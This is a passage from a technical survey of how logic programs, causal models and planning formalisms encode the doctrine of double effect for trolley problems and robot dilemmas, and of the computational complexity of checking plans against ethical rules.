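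Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018), in *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*, used the theory to encode Switch, Footbridge and Loop, with two people on the main track instead of five. They represented each situation as a collection of fluents. An action uses up some fluents and produces others, so when the trolley kills the man, a fluent for a dead person replaces the one for a person on the side track.

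For Switch, the program first finds that turning the trolley leads to fewer deaths than doing nothing. It then reruns the case with nobody on the side track. Turning the trolley still saves the two people, so the act is permissible. In Loop, the same query fails because an empty side track would not stop the trolley, so the doctrine of double effect forbids the act. This query removes the man before the agent acts, as in the test Thomson considered, whereas QUALM leaves him in place and removes only the harm.

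Instead of using this query for Footbridge, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues entered as a fact that throwing the man down is an intentional direct killing, and added a rule that such a killing cannot be the preferred action. Berreby and colleagues' objection to ACORDA therefore applies here too.

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues justified the fact by saying that the man's death is a direct effect of throwing him. But it is direct only because their encoding makes the man already dead when he lands on the track, before the trolley has moved. In Switch, the trolley kills the man in a separate step. If they had also encoded the fall and the collision separately in Footbridge, the death there would have been an indirect effect.

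They had criticized Pereira and Saptawijaya for lacking a general method, but described their own examples as hand-crafted. A year later, in *Human Reasoning, Computational Logic, and Ethical Decision Making*, Deckert, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues (2019) still entered the killing in Footbridge as a fact and called the work ongoing. They hoped to find a more general rule that would permit an act that does some good unless something abnormal is known about it. A direct intentional killing would count as abnormal, but a program would still need a way to recognize one to apply the rule without the programmer's help.

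## Event calculus and answer set programming, 2015 to 2022

Berreby and colleagues designed their 2015 program to work out whether a killing is a means of saving the five, which ACORDA had simply marked with a label. The program has two layers, both written in answer set programming. The lower layer describes the world in the event calculus and contains no moral terms. The upper layer holds the ethical rules, which apply to whatever events the lower layer produces, so a programmer can change the case without rewriting the rules. Each set of conclusions the solver finds, called an answer set, describes one possible course of events.

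### The model of the world

Events in the lower layer are either actions, which an agent must perform, or automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold. In the trolley program, the actions are `switch` and `push`. The automatic events are `run`, in which the train moves forward one section of track, and `crash`, in which it hits a group of people.

The Switch and Footbridge cases have the same setup. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, with five people on section 4, one person on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker on a bridge.

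As usual in the event calculus, a fluent holds from the moment after an event brings it about until another event ends it. But some fluents, such as the train's position, last only one moment. If nothing makes a fluent true, the program treats it as false.

A `crash` can occur only when the train and a group of people are on the same section. It kills the group and also ends the train's presence on that section. The fact that one event has both effects matters for the closeness problem. `crash` has priority over `run`, so a train that hits somebody does not keep moving.

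None of these facts describes a killing as intentional or states that pushing the man leads to his death. The program has to derive the death from where the man lands and how the train moves.

### Consequences and prevention

The program links events through their effects and preconditions. A fluent is a consequence of the event that brings it about, and an event is a consequence of each fluent required for it to happen. These links form chains. For example, the push puts the man on section 2, which is a precondition of the crash, so the crash is a consequence of the push.

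This relation cannot capture the rescue of the five, because the rescue is not an event. It consists in a crash that never happens. The program therefore has a second relation, "prevents". One event prevents another if it meets three conditions:

1. It ends a fluent that the other event needs, either directly or at an earlier point in a chain leading to that event.
2. The other event's remaining preconditions hold.
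3. The other event never occurs.

To check the first condition, the program has to follow chains of events that never took place. It uses a relation called hypothetical consequence, which relies on the general list of effects and preconditions and ignores what actually happened. The second condition keeps an agent from getting credit for averting something that was not about to happen, such as a collision on an empty track. The third rules out cases in which the harm happened in another way.

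### The ethical rules

The upper layer starts from rights, which it treats as a special kind of fluent. An event is undesirable if it ends a right and desirable if it brings one about. A crash, for example, is undesirable because it ends somebody's life. An action is wrong in itself if its immediate effect is to end a right. Pushing the man does not meet this definition because its immediate effect is only to move him. Berreby and colleagues defended this result by arguing that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself.

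An agent can do harm by causing a bad event or by preventing a good one, and can do good by causing a good event or by preventing a bad one. The condition on means therefore needs four rules, one for each combination:

| The act is impermissible if it | and this harm |
|---|---|
| causes a bad event | causes a good event |
| causes a bad event | prevents another bad event |
| prevents a good event | prevents a bad event |
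| prevents a good event | causes another good event |

The second rule is the one that matters for Footbridge. In simplified form, it is:

`impermissible(Act) <- consequence(Act, Harm), undesirable(Harm), prevents(Harm, OtherHarm), undesirable(OtherHarm)`

It forbids an act that leads to a bad event if that event in turn prevents another bad event.

As published, the last two rules can never apply. Both require the act to prevent a good event, so that event does not occur. But they also require the same event to cause or prevent something else, and under the program's definitions only an event that occurs can do that. The rules should have referred to the good event's absence. The trolley cases don't expose this error because they don't need these two rules. A case in which an official blocks one refugee's asylum so that somebody else can have the place would expose it.

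The four rules also serve as the condition on intention. Berreby and colleagues merged this condition with the one on means because they equated using an event as a means with intending it. On this view, the two conditions require the same computation unless a program represents intentions explicitly.

These rules would not forbid a pilot from bombing a factory because he hates the families beside it, since he intends their deaths as an end and not as a means. The program also does not represent the agent's goals, so it forbids an act whenever a harm leads to some good, whether or not the agent wanted that good.

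For proportionality, the program compares the numbers of people involved in the good and bad events.

### The solver's runs for Switch and Footbridge

The solver must choose either `push` or `switch`. It discards any answer set that contains an impermissible action, so only the answer set with `switch` remains. To see what happens after a push, Berreby and colleagues turned off the rule that discards impermissible actions.

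| Time | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent throws the switch, which puts the train on section 0 of the side track | The agent pushes the man onto section 2 of the main track, and the train runs to section 1 |
| 1 | The train runs to section 1 of the side track | The train runs to section 2 |
| 2 | The train runs to section 2 | The train hits the man, which kills him and stops the train |
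| 3 | The train runs to section 3 | |
| 4 | The train hits the one person and kills him | |

In the Switch run, the solver derives that throwing the switch prevents the crash into the five people. The crash on the side track does not prevent anything, so none of the rules about means applies.

After the push, the train hits the man, which ends its presence on section 2. The train would otherwise have run to sections 3 and 4 and hit the five, so the solver derives that the crash into the man prevents the crash into the five. Both crashes are undesirable, and the second rule forbids the push.

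This is an advance on ACORDA's label because the same rules give both verdicts, and the path of the train distinguishes the cases.

### The two stone-throwers

QUALM uses a but-for test to identify means. Berreby and colleagues rejected that test as a definition of cause because of a standard example with two stone-throwers. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy is standing by with another rock and would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Under the but-for test, Suzy did not cause the bottle to break, because it would have broken anyway, yet she is plainly responsible. Berreby and colleagues' program uses only the events that occurred. Suzy's throw led to the shattering, so the shattering is a consequence of her throw, whatever Billy would have done.

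They chose the event calculus over structural equations because equations between variables do not distinguish a lasting condition from a change, or an action from an omission. They considered both distinctions central to responsibility.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel objected in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that the program determines causes by "simple syntactical means" instead of counterfactual reasoning. In other words, it follows links the programmer wrote between effects and preconditions, and doesn't test what would have happened under different conditions.

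The objection is strongest against "prevents". Berreby and colleagues' second condition does not guarantee, contrary to their claim, that the prevented event would otherwise have happened. Suppose a boulder on section 3 of the main track, just beyond the man who was pushed, would have stopped the train without him. The program would still classify the crash into the man as preventing the crash into the five, because the hypothetical chain runs from section 2 to section 4 and omits the boulder. Under a but-for test it would not count as prevention, since the five were safe anyway. However, the but-for test fails in the bottle case, which the program handles correctly.

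The published Switch run has a similar weakness. At time 0 the train also runs from section 0 to section 1 of the main track, so at time 1 it is on both tracks. In the solver's output, only the train on the side track continues after that. The output records the switch as saving the five because the switch ends the train's presence on section 0, but the train has already moved on from there. The verdict is right, but the recorded reason does not explain why the train never reaches the five.

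### Separate theories of the good and the right

Two years later Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, split the two layers into four models:

- The action model works out what happens after each action.
- The causal model works out which events led to which.
- The model of the Good says which events are good or bad, and by how much.
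- The model of the Right says which actions are permissible.

A programmer can replace one model and keep the others. The framework has eight theories of the Right, including act utilitarianism, a Kantian rule and the doctrine of double effect. It also has a theory of the Good based on values and another based on rights.

In the test case, a doctor chooses among three experimental treatments for 100 patients. Under the Gamma treatment, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

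| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Double effect, if the Good is helpfulness | Double effect, if the Good is respect for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | Impermissible | Impermissible |

The verdict on Alpha depends on the model of the Good. If the Good is helpfulness, a cure counts in favor of a treatment, a death counts against it and an unchanged patient counts for nothing, so Alpha's 15 cures and 20 deaths give it a score of −5. Under the theory of rights, an event is good if it involves people and violates no right, so the 65 unchanged patients also count in Alpha's favor and its score rises to 60.

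Gamma fails because the deaths lead to the cures. Act utilitarianism would choose it if the Good is helpfulness, because it has the best balance of cures over deaths. But the program does not derive the link between the deaths and the cures, which the programmer entered as an effect of the killings. The program also gives the same verdict whether the doctor counted on the deaths or hoped everybody would live and used the organs only after some patients had died.

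The new version of the doctrine leaves out prevention. Its rule on means forbids an action only if a bad consequence leads to a good one. This works for the treatments, because a cure is an event, but it would not work for the trolley world of 2015, where the five are saved because a crash does not happen. The framework would count the one death but not the five lives saved, so it would forbid even Switch for doing more harm than good. A programmer could avoid this by adding the rescue as an event.

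### Four causal relations and four tests

Prevention returned in the next paper, by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*. It extends the action model to plans with several actions and treats omissions as events. It also separates outcomes that happen automatically from those that depend on somebody's choice:

| | The outcome is an automatic event | The outcome is somebody's choice |
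|---|---|---|
| The first event helps to bring it about | Causes | Enables |
| The first event stops it from coming about | Prevents | Excludes |

If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables Pat's action. Legal theorists disagree about whether John also causes the harm. Berreby and colleagues left the question open, but showed that one extra rule would make anyone who enables a harmful choice a cause of the harm.

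The distinction matters for double effect because many harms used as means work through other people's choices. The terror bomber wants the enemy to surrender, and Foot's judge wants the mob to go home. In both cases, the killing would at most enable the choice that brings about the good. If a rule on means covered only causing and preventing, it could miss both of these standard examples. The 2018 paper doesn't restate the doctrine, so it doesn't settle which relations a rule on means should cover.

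Once the program has found a causal relation, it can put four further questions to it:

| Property | Question | Usual effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | If the agent had chosen otherwise and all else had stayed the same, would the outcome have been different? | Increases it |
| Cruciality | Was this choice the only one that could have led to the outcome? | Increases it |
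| Extrinsic necessity | Without this choice, would the outcome have happened whatever anybody did? | Reduces it |
| Elicited necessity | After this choice, was it impossible for anybody to stop the outcome? | Increases it |

To answer them, the program builds a tree of simulations. It reverses each choice in the original story, one at a time, and then explores every choice that this makes possible. In one example, Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, moves the driver to safety and calls for help. If Paul doesn't give first aid, the driver dies and the later choices never arise. If he leaves out only the call, the driver recovers partly, but Paul can then help with muscle rehabilitation, which leads to a full recovery.

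The but-for test returns as a way to measure responsibility after the program has identified a cause. Its new answer about the bottle depends on whether the programmer treats Billy's throw as a choice or as an automatic event. If it is a choice, Billy stays still when the program reverses Suzy's throw, because the program does not let other agents perform actions that they did not perform in the original story. The bottle survives, so Suzy's throw passes the but-for test, but it fails the cruciality test because Billy could have thrown. If Billy's throw is an automatic event, triggered whenever Suzy fails to throw, the bottle breaks anyway and her throw fails both tests.

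Berreby and colleagues said their model still handled intentions only implicitly. They also deferred cases in which more causes are present than the outcome needs.

### Causes as parts of sufficient sets

Bourgne and Ganascia took up those cases with new co-authors, including Sarmiento and Inoue, in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022). The paper used the legal scholar Richard Wright's definition of cause, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, a condition caused an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without it.

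Their main example has two factories beside a lake that supplies a village with water. One makes loudspeakers and the other makes medicines. The medicine factory's waste would be harmless if its treatment plant were working, but the plant is out of order, so the waste from either factory is enough to leave the village without drinking water. If both start production at once, neither is a cause under the but-for test, because the village would have lost its water even if only one had started, but both are causes under the NESS test. If the loudspeaker factory starts first and has already polluted the lake when the other starts, only the loudspeaker factory is a cause under the NESS test.

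The formal definition works backwards from the outcome. Let *s* stand for waste from the loudspeaker factory, *m* for waste from the medicine factory and *b* for the broken treatment plant. Pollution enters the lake if *s* ∨ (*m* ∧ *b*) is true. The program proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Find each smallest set of true facts that makes the formula true. If both factories are running, these sets are {*s*} and {*m*, *b*}.
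2. For each fact in a set, find the event that last made it true, and check that it stayed true until the outcome.
3. Count those events as direct causes.
4. If one of them was an automatic event, ask in the same way what triggered it, and continue back to somebody's action or to the initial state.

The first two steps exclude earlier events that made no difference to the outcome. Sarmiento and colleagues showed this with an electrical circuit in which a person receives a shock if the power is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. Switch 1 starts closed, but one person opens it at the same moment as another closes switch 2. Then switch 3 closes and the power comes on at the same time. An earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski counts the initial position of switch 1 among the causes, although that switch is open when the shock occurs. Under the new definition, the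 causes are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power. Sarmiento and colleagues considered excluding switch 3 because switch 2 was already closed, but decided that the order in which the switches closed matters for responsibility, not causation.

An extended version of the paper translates the definition into answer set programming and proves the translation sound and complete. For formulas in a standard form, the program finds exactly the causes that satisfy the definition.

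The definition would help with the case of the two allied countries, on which QUALM's simple query failed. Each country's killings are enough to terrorize the enemy, so they are a necessary part of their own sufficient set. A program could therefore recognize both countries' killings as causes without first grouping the countries together.

Sarmiento and colleagues also explained why a program should trace the events that lead from an action to a death. Some trolley programs make five deaths or one a direct effect of the agent's choice, which in their view equates pulling the lever with shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the choice and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the train turned, such a program would attribute that death to the person at the switch.

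Yet their definition does not include "prevents", which they left to future work, and Footbridge needs that relation or something like it. The definition traces the five people's survival to the initial state, because they were alive at the start and no event made them alive again. It does not count the man's body stopping the train among the causes. The theory thus handles causation better than the 2015 program did, but cannot yet replace that program for Footbridge, the doctrine's best-known case.

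### Later definitions of cause

Related work continues in the situation calculus, another logic of actions and their effects. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) deals with actions that can have more than one outcome, whereas Sarmiento and colleagues assumed that every action has a fixed result. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) starts from the action that last made an effect true, called its primary cause, and then adds earlier actions that made the primary cause possible. If a worker repairs a failed system and it fails again, the repair counts as a cause of the second failure's effect, because a system that is already broken cannot fail.

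A rule on means that used this broad notion of cause would have to be written carefully to handle such helpful acts. Otherwise, it could treat a harm as a means merely because the harm made some later, unrelated good possible.

The but-for test is still used in this literature. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) bases its definition of cause on the test and recommends that definition partly because it is simple enough to use in programming robots.

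## Causal models and action plans, 2016 to 2020

Berreby and colleagues had avoided structural equations, partly because they do not distinguish actions from omissions. In 2016, the Danish philosopher Martin Mose Bentzen nevertheless used them to formalize a version of the doctrine and applied it to a dilemma from a robotics laboratory. Computer scientists in Freiburg then worked with him to implement the approach in software. They later extended it from single acts to plans with many steps.

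### The rescue robot

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot linked to a simulator that predicts what will happen to the robot and to anyone near it. Twice a second, the simulator can test about 30 possible movements, looking ten seconds ahead. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a movement that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the movement that leaves the human in the least danger, even at some risk to itself.

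In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the human and drove towards a virtual hole that it could not detect. The rescue robot intercepted it every time. Winfield and colleagues then added another stand-in that headed for the hole at the same time. In 33 runs, the rescue robot saved one of the two 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times.

The 14 failures occurred because the program chose a new movement every half second and had no rule for ranking the two rescues, not because the robot lacked time. The robot sometimes started towards one stand-in, turned towards the other and reached neither. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explained that the team had left out such a rule partly because ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. He later argued, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, that engineers can build a robot that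 judges acts by their consequences, because a simulator can estimate them. He found it much harder to see how to build one that follows duties.

In *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots*, Bentzen (2016) formalized the doctrine because he thought that social robots would need principles that go beyond consequences. He drew on Judea Pearl's work on causation and John Horty's on the logic of agency to build a formal model of actions, causes, intentions and utilities. The doctrine permits an act if a certain formula is true in the model.

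Bentzen did not think every robot should follow the doctrine. In an abstract for the same conference, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, he recommended that self-driving cars and many rescue robots follow a stricter principle, under which they should make things better for most people without making them worse for anyone. He reserved double effect for disasters that threaten many lives and for military uses. He acknowledged that it is difficult to draw precise boundaries between these contexts.

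Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called Bentzen's formalization an important first step but noted that nobody had implemented it. By then Bentzen and the computer scientist Felix Lindner had started a project to do so.

### Causal agency models

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, presented a software library that checks acts against several ethical principles, including double effect. HERA stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". For each situation, a programmer writes a causal agency model with five main parts:

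- **Actions.** The agent chooses exactly one of them. Refraining counts as an action too.
- **Consequences.** Each is a statement that turns out true or false, such as "the five die".
- **Equations.** Each consequence has one equation, which determines whether it is true from the actions and the other consequences.
- **Intentions.** For each action, the programmer lists what the agent intends by it. The list must include the action itself and must not contradict itself, and it may include only consequences that the action influences.
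- **Utilities.** Each action and consequence has a whole number for its moral value. The absence of a consequence can also have a value, so that preventing five deaths can count as good.

The equations cannot form a loop, so HERA can first work out the consequences that depend only on the actions, then the consequences that depend on those, and so on.

HERA uses the but-for test for causation, which sets the possible cause to false and checks whether the effect still occurs. Lindner and colleagues call anything an act causes in this sense a direct consequence of the act, no matter how many steps separate them.

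An act is permissible under double effect if it meets five conditions. In the formulas, *a* is the act, *c* and *d* stand for any of its direct consequences, and *u* gives the utility:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. The act itself is good or neutral. | *u*(*a*) ≥ 0 |
| 2. The agent intends no bad consequence. | If the agent intends *c*, then *u*(*c*) ≥ 0 |
| 3. The agent intends some good consequence. | For some *c*, the agent intends *c* and *u*(*c*) > 0 |
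| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one. | There are no *c* and *d* such that *c* causes *d*, *u*(*c*) < 0 and *u*(*d*) > 0 |
| 5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones. | The utilities of all the direct consequences add up to more than 0 |

The second and third conditions split Mangan's requirement that the agent intend the good effect and not the bad one. The fifth condition reduces proportionality to a sum.

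The published definition of a direct consequence covers only events that happen, but the published verdicts follow only if it also covers events that the act prevents. Otherwise the only direct consequence of throwing the switch would be the one man's death, and HERA would forbid the act.

### Switch, the lying robot and the boat

With the variables renamed, the equations for Switch are `one_dies := throw` and `five_die := not throw`. Each death is worth −1 and each survival +1. The agent intends to throw the switch and to prevent the five deaths. If the agent throws it, HERA checks the conditions as follows:

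1. Throwing a switch is neutral in itself.
2. The only consequence that the agent intends is the survival of the five, which is worth +5, so the agent intends nothing bad.
3. For the same reason, the agent intends something good.
4. If one sets `one_dies` to false and leaves `throw` true, the five still live. The man's death is therefore not a means to saving them.
5. The utilities add up to −1 + 5 = 4.

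HERA therefore permits the act. In the second case, a care robot wants an elderly man, Mr. Smith, to exercise. It tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie, but it works. The model is a single chain:

| Equation | Utility |
|---|---|
| `false_belief := lie` | −1 |
| `motivated := false_belief` | 0 |
| `exercises := motivated` | 0 |
| `healthy := exercises` | +5 |

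The robot intends only that Mr. Smith be healthy, so the lie meets the second and third conditions. It also meets the first if lying is neutral in itself. The utilities again add up to 4, which meets the fifth. But if one sets `false_belief` to false, Mr. Smith is no longer motivated, does not exercise and does not become healthy. The false belief, a bad consequence, has therefore produced a good one, so the fourth condition forbids the lie.

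Because the totals are equal, the different verdicts must come from the condition on means. The reason for the second verdict, however, depends on where the −1 is assigned. Lindner and colleagues also considered assigning it to the act of lying instead of to the false belief. The lie would then violate the first condition, and there would be no bad consequence for the fourth to rule out.

In the third case, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest person overboard, the other three will survive. HERA permits this because, in the model, the biggest person would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. This result depends on how the modeler describes the death.

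Lindner and colleagues compared double effect with two other principles. The utilitarian principle permits only the options with the highest total utility. The Pareto principle permits any option unless another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Throw the man overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
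| Utilitarian | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permissible | Not applicable | Permissible | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |

The "not applicable" entries appear because HERA models refraining as an action with no direct consequences, although the paper's text describes refraining as permissible in two of the cases.

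The utilitarian and Pareto principles agree about the boat, since the biggest person dies either way and throwing him overboard saves the others. They disagree about refraining in the other two cases. Lindner and colleagues considered such disagreements informative because *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) had reported them in exactly the dilemmas that people rated as difficult. A robot with several principles could therefore hesitate, or ask a person, when its principles conflict. The project's robot, IMMANUEL, explains its verdicts by naming the condition that an act violates. For instance, it can tell a user that lying "would mean to utilize a bad means".

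The rescue dilemma also fits this format. Suppose the robot can save the first person, save the second or do nothing, and each person falls into the hole unless the robot saves that person. If the robot saves the first person, the second falls, but the rescue does not cause the fall, because setting it to false would still leave the second person unsaved. The only direct consequence is the first person's survival, so the act meets all five conditions, as does saving the second person. The doctrine permits either rescue and gives no reason to prefer one, so the robot would still need a way to pick one and stick to it.

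### Listed intentions and unwanted benefits

HERA can handle a case that several earlier programs could not, in which a pilot bombs a factory because he hates the families beside it. If the programmer lists the families' deaths among the pilot's intentions, the second condition forbids the raid. The programmer has to enter this intention because the software does not infer it.

Programmers also have some freedom over which steps of a plan to list as intended. In the lying case, the robot intends only the final result. *Formal Ethics for Social Robots* (Bentzen, 2017) gives an example with a longer list, involving a hacked self-driving vehicle. Pushing a small car gets it smashed, the smashed car stops the vehicle, and four people survive. The list includes stopping the vehicle and saving the four people but omits smashing the car, even though both depend on it. If smashing the car counts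 as bad, the fourth condition forbids the push in any case, but whether the push also violates the second condition depends on whether smashing the car is on the list.

The fourth condition does not refer to intentions, which makes it too strict in some cases. Suppose that in Switch the man's death leaves a job vacant and an unemployed person gets it. If a programmer adds the equation `job_filled := one_dies`, with a utility of +1, the death has a good consequence in the model. HERA would then forbid throwing the switch, even though the agent did not intend to fill the job. More thorough models are more likely to contain incidental benefits like this.

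The condition also has trouble with cases where the agent harms the person it is trying to help. In Winfield and colleagues' original illustration, the robot keeps a person from falling into the hole by colliding with her. They rated the danger of the collision at 4 out of 10 and the fall at 10. If a programmer gives both events negative utilities in HERA and makes the fall depend on the collision, the collision is a bad consequence that produces a good one. The doctrine would then forbid the rescue, and by the same reasoning it would forbid a painful injection that cures the patient.

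Lindner and colleagues recognized part of this problem. Their models do not represent who is affected, so a principle cannot take into account that the person harmed also benefits. They also acknowledged that having to build each model by hand is a limitation. To begin addressing this, they added a version in which the robot assigns probabilities to several models and updates them as it observes people's reactions.

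### From single acts to plans

A household robot usually needs a plan with several steps, and judging each step separately can give the wrong answer. A utilitarian who did so would reject a small loss now even if it were necessary for a large gain later. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner and colleagues therefore applied ethical principles to whole plans. They presented the work at a conference in 2019, and *Felix Lindner Publications* also lists a 2020 journal version.

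They used a standard planning language in which variables describe the state of the world and actions change their values. The agent chooses the actions in its plan. Other changes, such as the movement of the trolley, happen automatically at fixed times. A planning task also includes an initial situation and a goal, and the programmer assigns utilities to actions and facts.

In Switch, the trolley is at the start of the track, the lever points right, towards the five people, and the goal is for them to be alive at the end. The plan has one action, pulling the lever at time 0. At time 1 the trolley moves onto the left track, and at time 2 it hits the one man there. The final state contains his death, worth −1, and the survival of the five, worth +5.

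The plan is permissible under double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. No action in the plan has a negative utility.
2. At least one part of the goal is good.
3. No part of the goal is bad.
4. No bad fact that is true at the end is a means to any part of the goal.
5. The utilities of all the facts in the final state add up to more than 0.

The goal replaces HERA's separate list of intentions, and the fourth condition now concerns only means to the goal. The job vacancy would no longer make Switch impermissible, because the goal does not include filling it.

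### Deleting effects

To test whether a fact is a means, the program deletes it from the effects of some of the plan's actions and runs the plan again, skipping any later action that has become impossible. The fact is a means if some choice of deletions makes the plan miss part of a goal that it originally reached.

Lindner and colleagues gave two examples to show why the simpler options, deleting one occurrence of the effect at a time or deleting all of them at once, are not enough.

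In the first example, the plan is to make an object visible by switching on a lamp and lighting a candle. Each action has the effect of lighting the room. If one deletes this effect from only one action, the other still lights the room, so the object stays visible unless one deletes the effect from both. Testing one occurrence at a time would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that lighting the room did not help make the object visible.

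The second example has a single switch that turns a light on if it is off and off if it is on. The plan presses it twice. Suppose the light is off at the start and the goal is for it to be off at the end:

| Presses deleted | State of the light at the end | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Yes |
| Either one | On | No |
| Both | Off | Yes |

Deleting every press would suggest that pressing the switch did not affect the result. But once the first press has turned the light on, the agent needs the second to turn it off again. To cover both examples, the program has to consider every subset of the occurrences.

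This helps when no single harm is necessary to achieve the goal. Suppose a plan includes two terror bombings, each of which kills enough civilians to end the war. If both have the effect `civilians_killed`, the program can delete both occurrences and find that the war continues, so the deaths are a means. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's similar example of two allied countries, someone had to group the killings beforehand. But the new test examines only one fact at a time. If the programmer writes `killed_in_first_city` and `killed_in_second_city` instead, the war still ends when either fact is deleted, so neither set of deaths counts as a means.

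The definition is also limited because it deletes effects only from the agent's own actions. In Switch, the man dies as an effect of the trolley's automatic movement, so there is nothing to delete and his death cannot be a means, which is the expected verdict. However, a programmer might also describe the terror bomber's explosion as an automatic event that follows the dropping of the bombs. The deaths would then be an effect of the explosion, and the test could not classify them as a means even if they were the only thing that ended the war. HERA does not have this problem, because one can set any consequence to false by hand.

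The fourth condition covers only bad facts that are true at the end, so it also does not count harm that the agent later repairs. For example, an agent could break somebody's arm to reach its goal and then have the arm treated. Lindner and colleagues noted that programmers can prevent this by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true. Programmers must therefore anticipate which harms need such a fact.

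### How hard it is to check a plan

Lindner and colleagues also examined how much work it takes to check a plan. They compared six rules, which give different verdicts on the trolley cases:

| Rule | What the rule requires | Turning the trolley in Switch | Pushing the man in Footbridge | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in the plan is bad in itself | Permissible | Impermissible | Polynomial time |
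| Utilitarian | No reachable state is better than the final one | Permissible | Permissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out actions would not avoid any harm in the final state | Impermissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | No other plan would avoid any harm in the final state | Impermissible | Impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to the goal | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
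| Double effect | The plan meets the five conditions above | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |

Pushing the man violates the doctrine of double effect in two ways, but both depend on the encoding, which gives pushing a utility of −1 and makes the death an immediate effect of the push.

The Asimovian rule is modeled on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm. The rule permits no option in either trolley case, because every option leaves somebody dead whom another option would have saved. It would also permit the rescue robot no option whenever the robot had time to reach only one person.

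The last column shows how the work of checking grows in the worst case as plans and situations get larger. The deontological rule is easy to check, since the program only has to look at each action once. Double effect is harder because of its fourth condition, though the other four are also quick to check.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. To prove that a plan uses harm as a means, it is enough to name a harmful fact, part of the goal, and the places from which to delete the harm. The computer reruns the plan with those deletions and confirms that it misses that part of the goal. Finding the right deletions is the hard part. If a harm occurs as an effect of 30 actions, there are 2³⁰ possible sets of deletions, more than a billion. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in its class, so computer scientists do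 not expect a method that is fast in every case.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in co-NP and, most researchers believe, much harder problems. The utilitarian rule is in PSPACE because the program must check whether any other plan would lead to a better state, and such a plan might be extremely long. For double effect, the program only has to examine variations on the plan it already has.

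Lindner and colleagues proved the utilitarian result by taking an arbitrary planning problem and adding two rewards, each worth 1. The agent can collect the first at any time, but the second only after solving the original problem. A plan that collects just the first reward is permissible only if the original problem has no solution. Checking whether that plan is permissible therefore also determines whether the original problem is solvable, and deciding solvability for planning problems is already known to be PSPACE-complete.

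For the co-NP results, they used a well-known logic puzzle called 3SAT. It consists of a list of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*", and the question is whether one can make each variable true or false in such a way that every clause is satisfied. They first turned the puzzle into a plan for the do-no-harm rule. A harm is present at the start, all the variables are false, and the plan proceeds as follows:

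1. For each variable, one action makes it true.
2. For each clause, one action marks the clause as satisfied if the variables satisfy it.
3. The next action reaches the goal, and also removes the harm if every clause is marked.
4. The last action restores the harm.

The only way to avoid the harm is to leave out the last action and have every clause marked. Leaving out an action in step 1 keeps its variable false, so choosing which of these actions to leave out amounts to choosing an answer to the puzzle. The plan is impermissible if the puzzle has a solution, because the harm was then avoidable, and permissible otherwise. To judge the plan, the program must therefore in effect solve the puzzle.

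The proof for instrumental harm is similar, except that one deletes effects instead of actions. The remaining effects trigger automatic events, which set the variables. For double effect, Lindner and colleagues also gave the goal a utility of 2, so that it is good and outweighs the harm.

Despite these results, the doctrine can be practical for short plans. In both trolley cases, the agent performs only one action, so there is almost nothing to search. Computation time becomes a concern when many actions have the same harmful effect. The results also apply only to checking an existing plan, whereas a robot would first have to find a permissible one. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) tested several ways of doing so for the do-no-harm rule.

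### Instrumental harm without avoidable harm

Lindner and colleagues constructed a case in which a plan passes the do-no-harm rule but fails the rule against instrumental harm. This is surprising because a plan that does no harm would seem unable to use harm as a means.

The plan's one action makes two facts, *p* and *h*, true. Both are false at the start, and only *h* is harmful. After the action, an automatic event brings about the goal if *p* and *h* are both true or both false, and it makes *h* true whatever their values.

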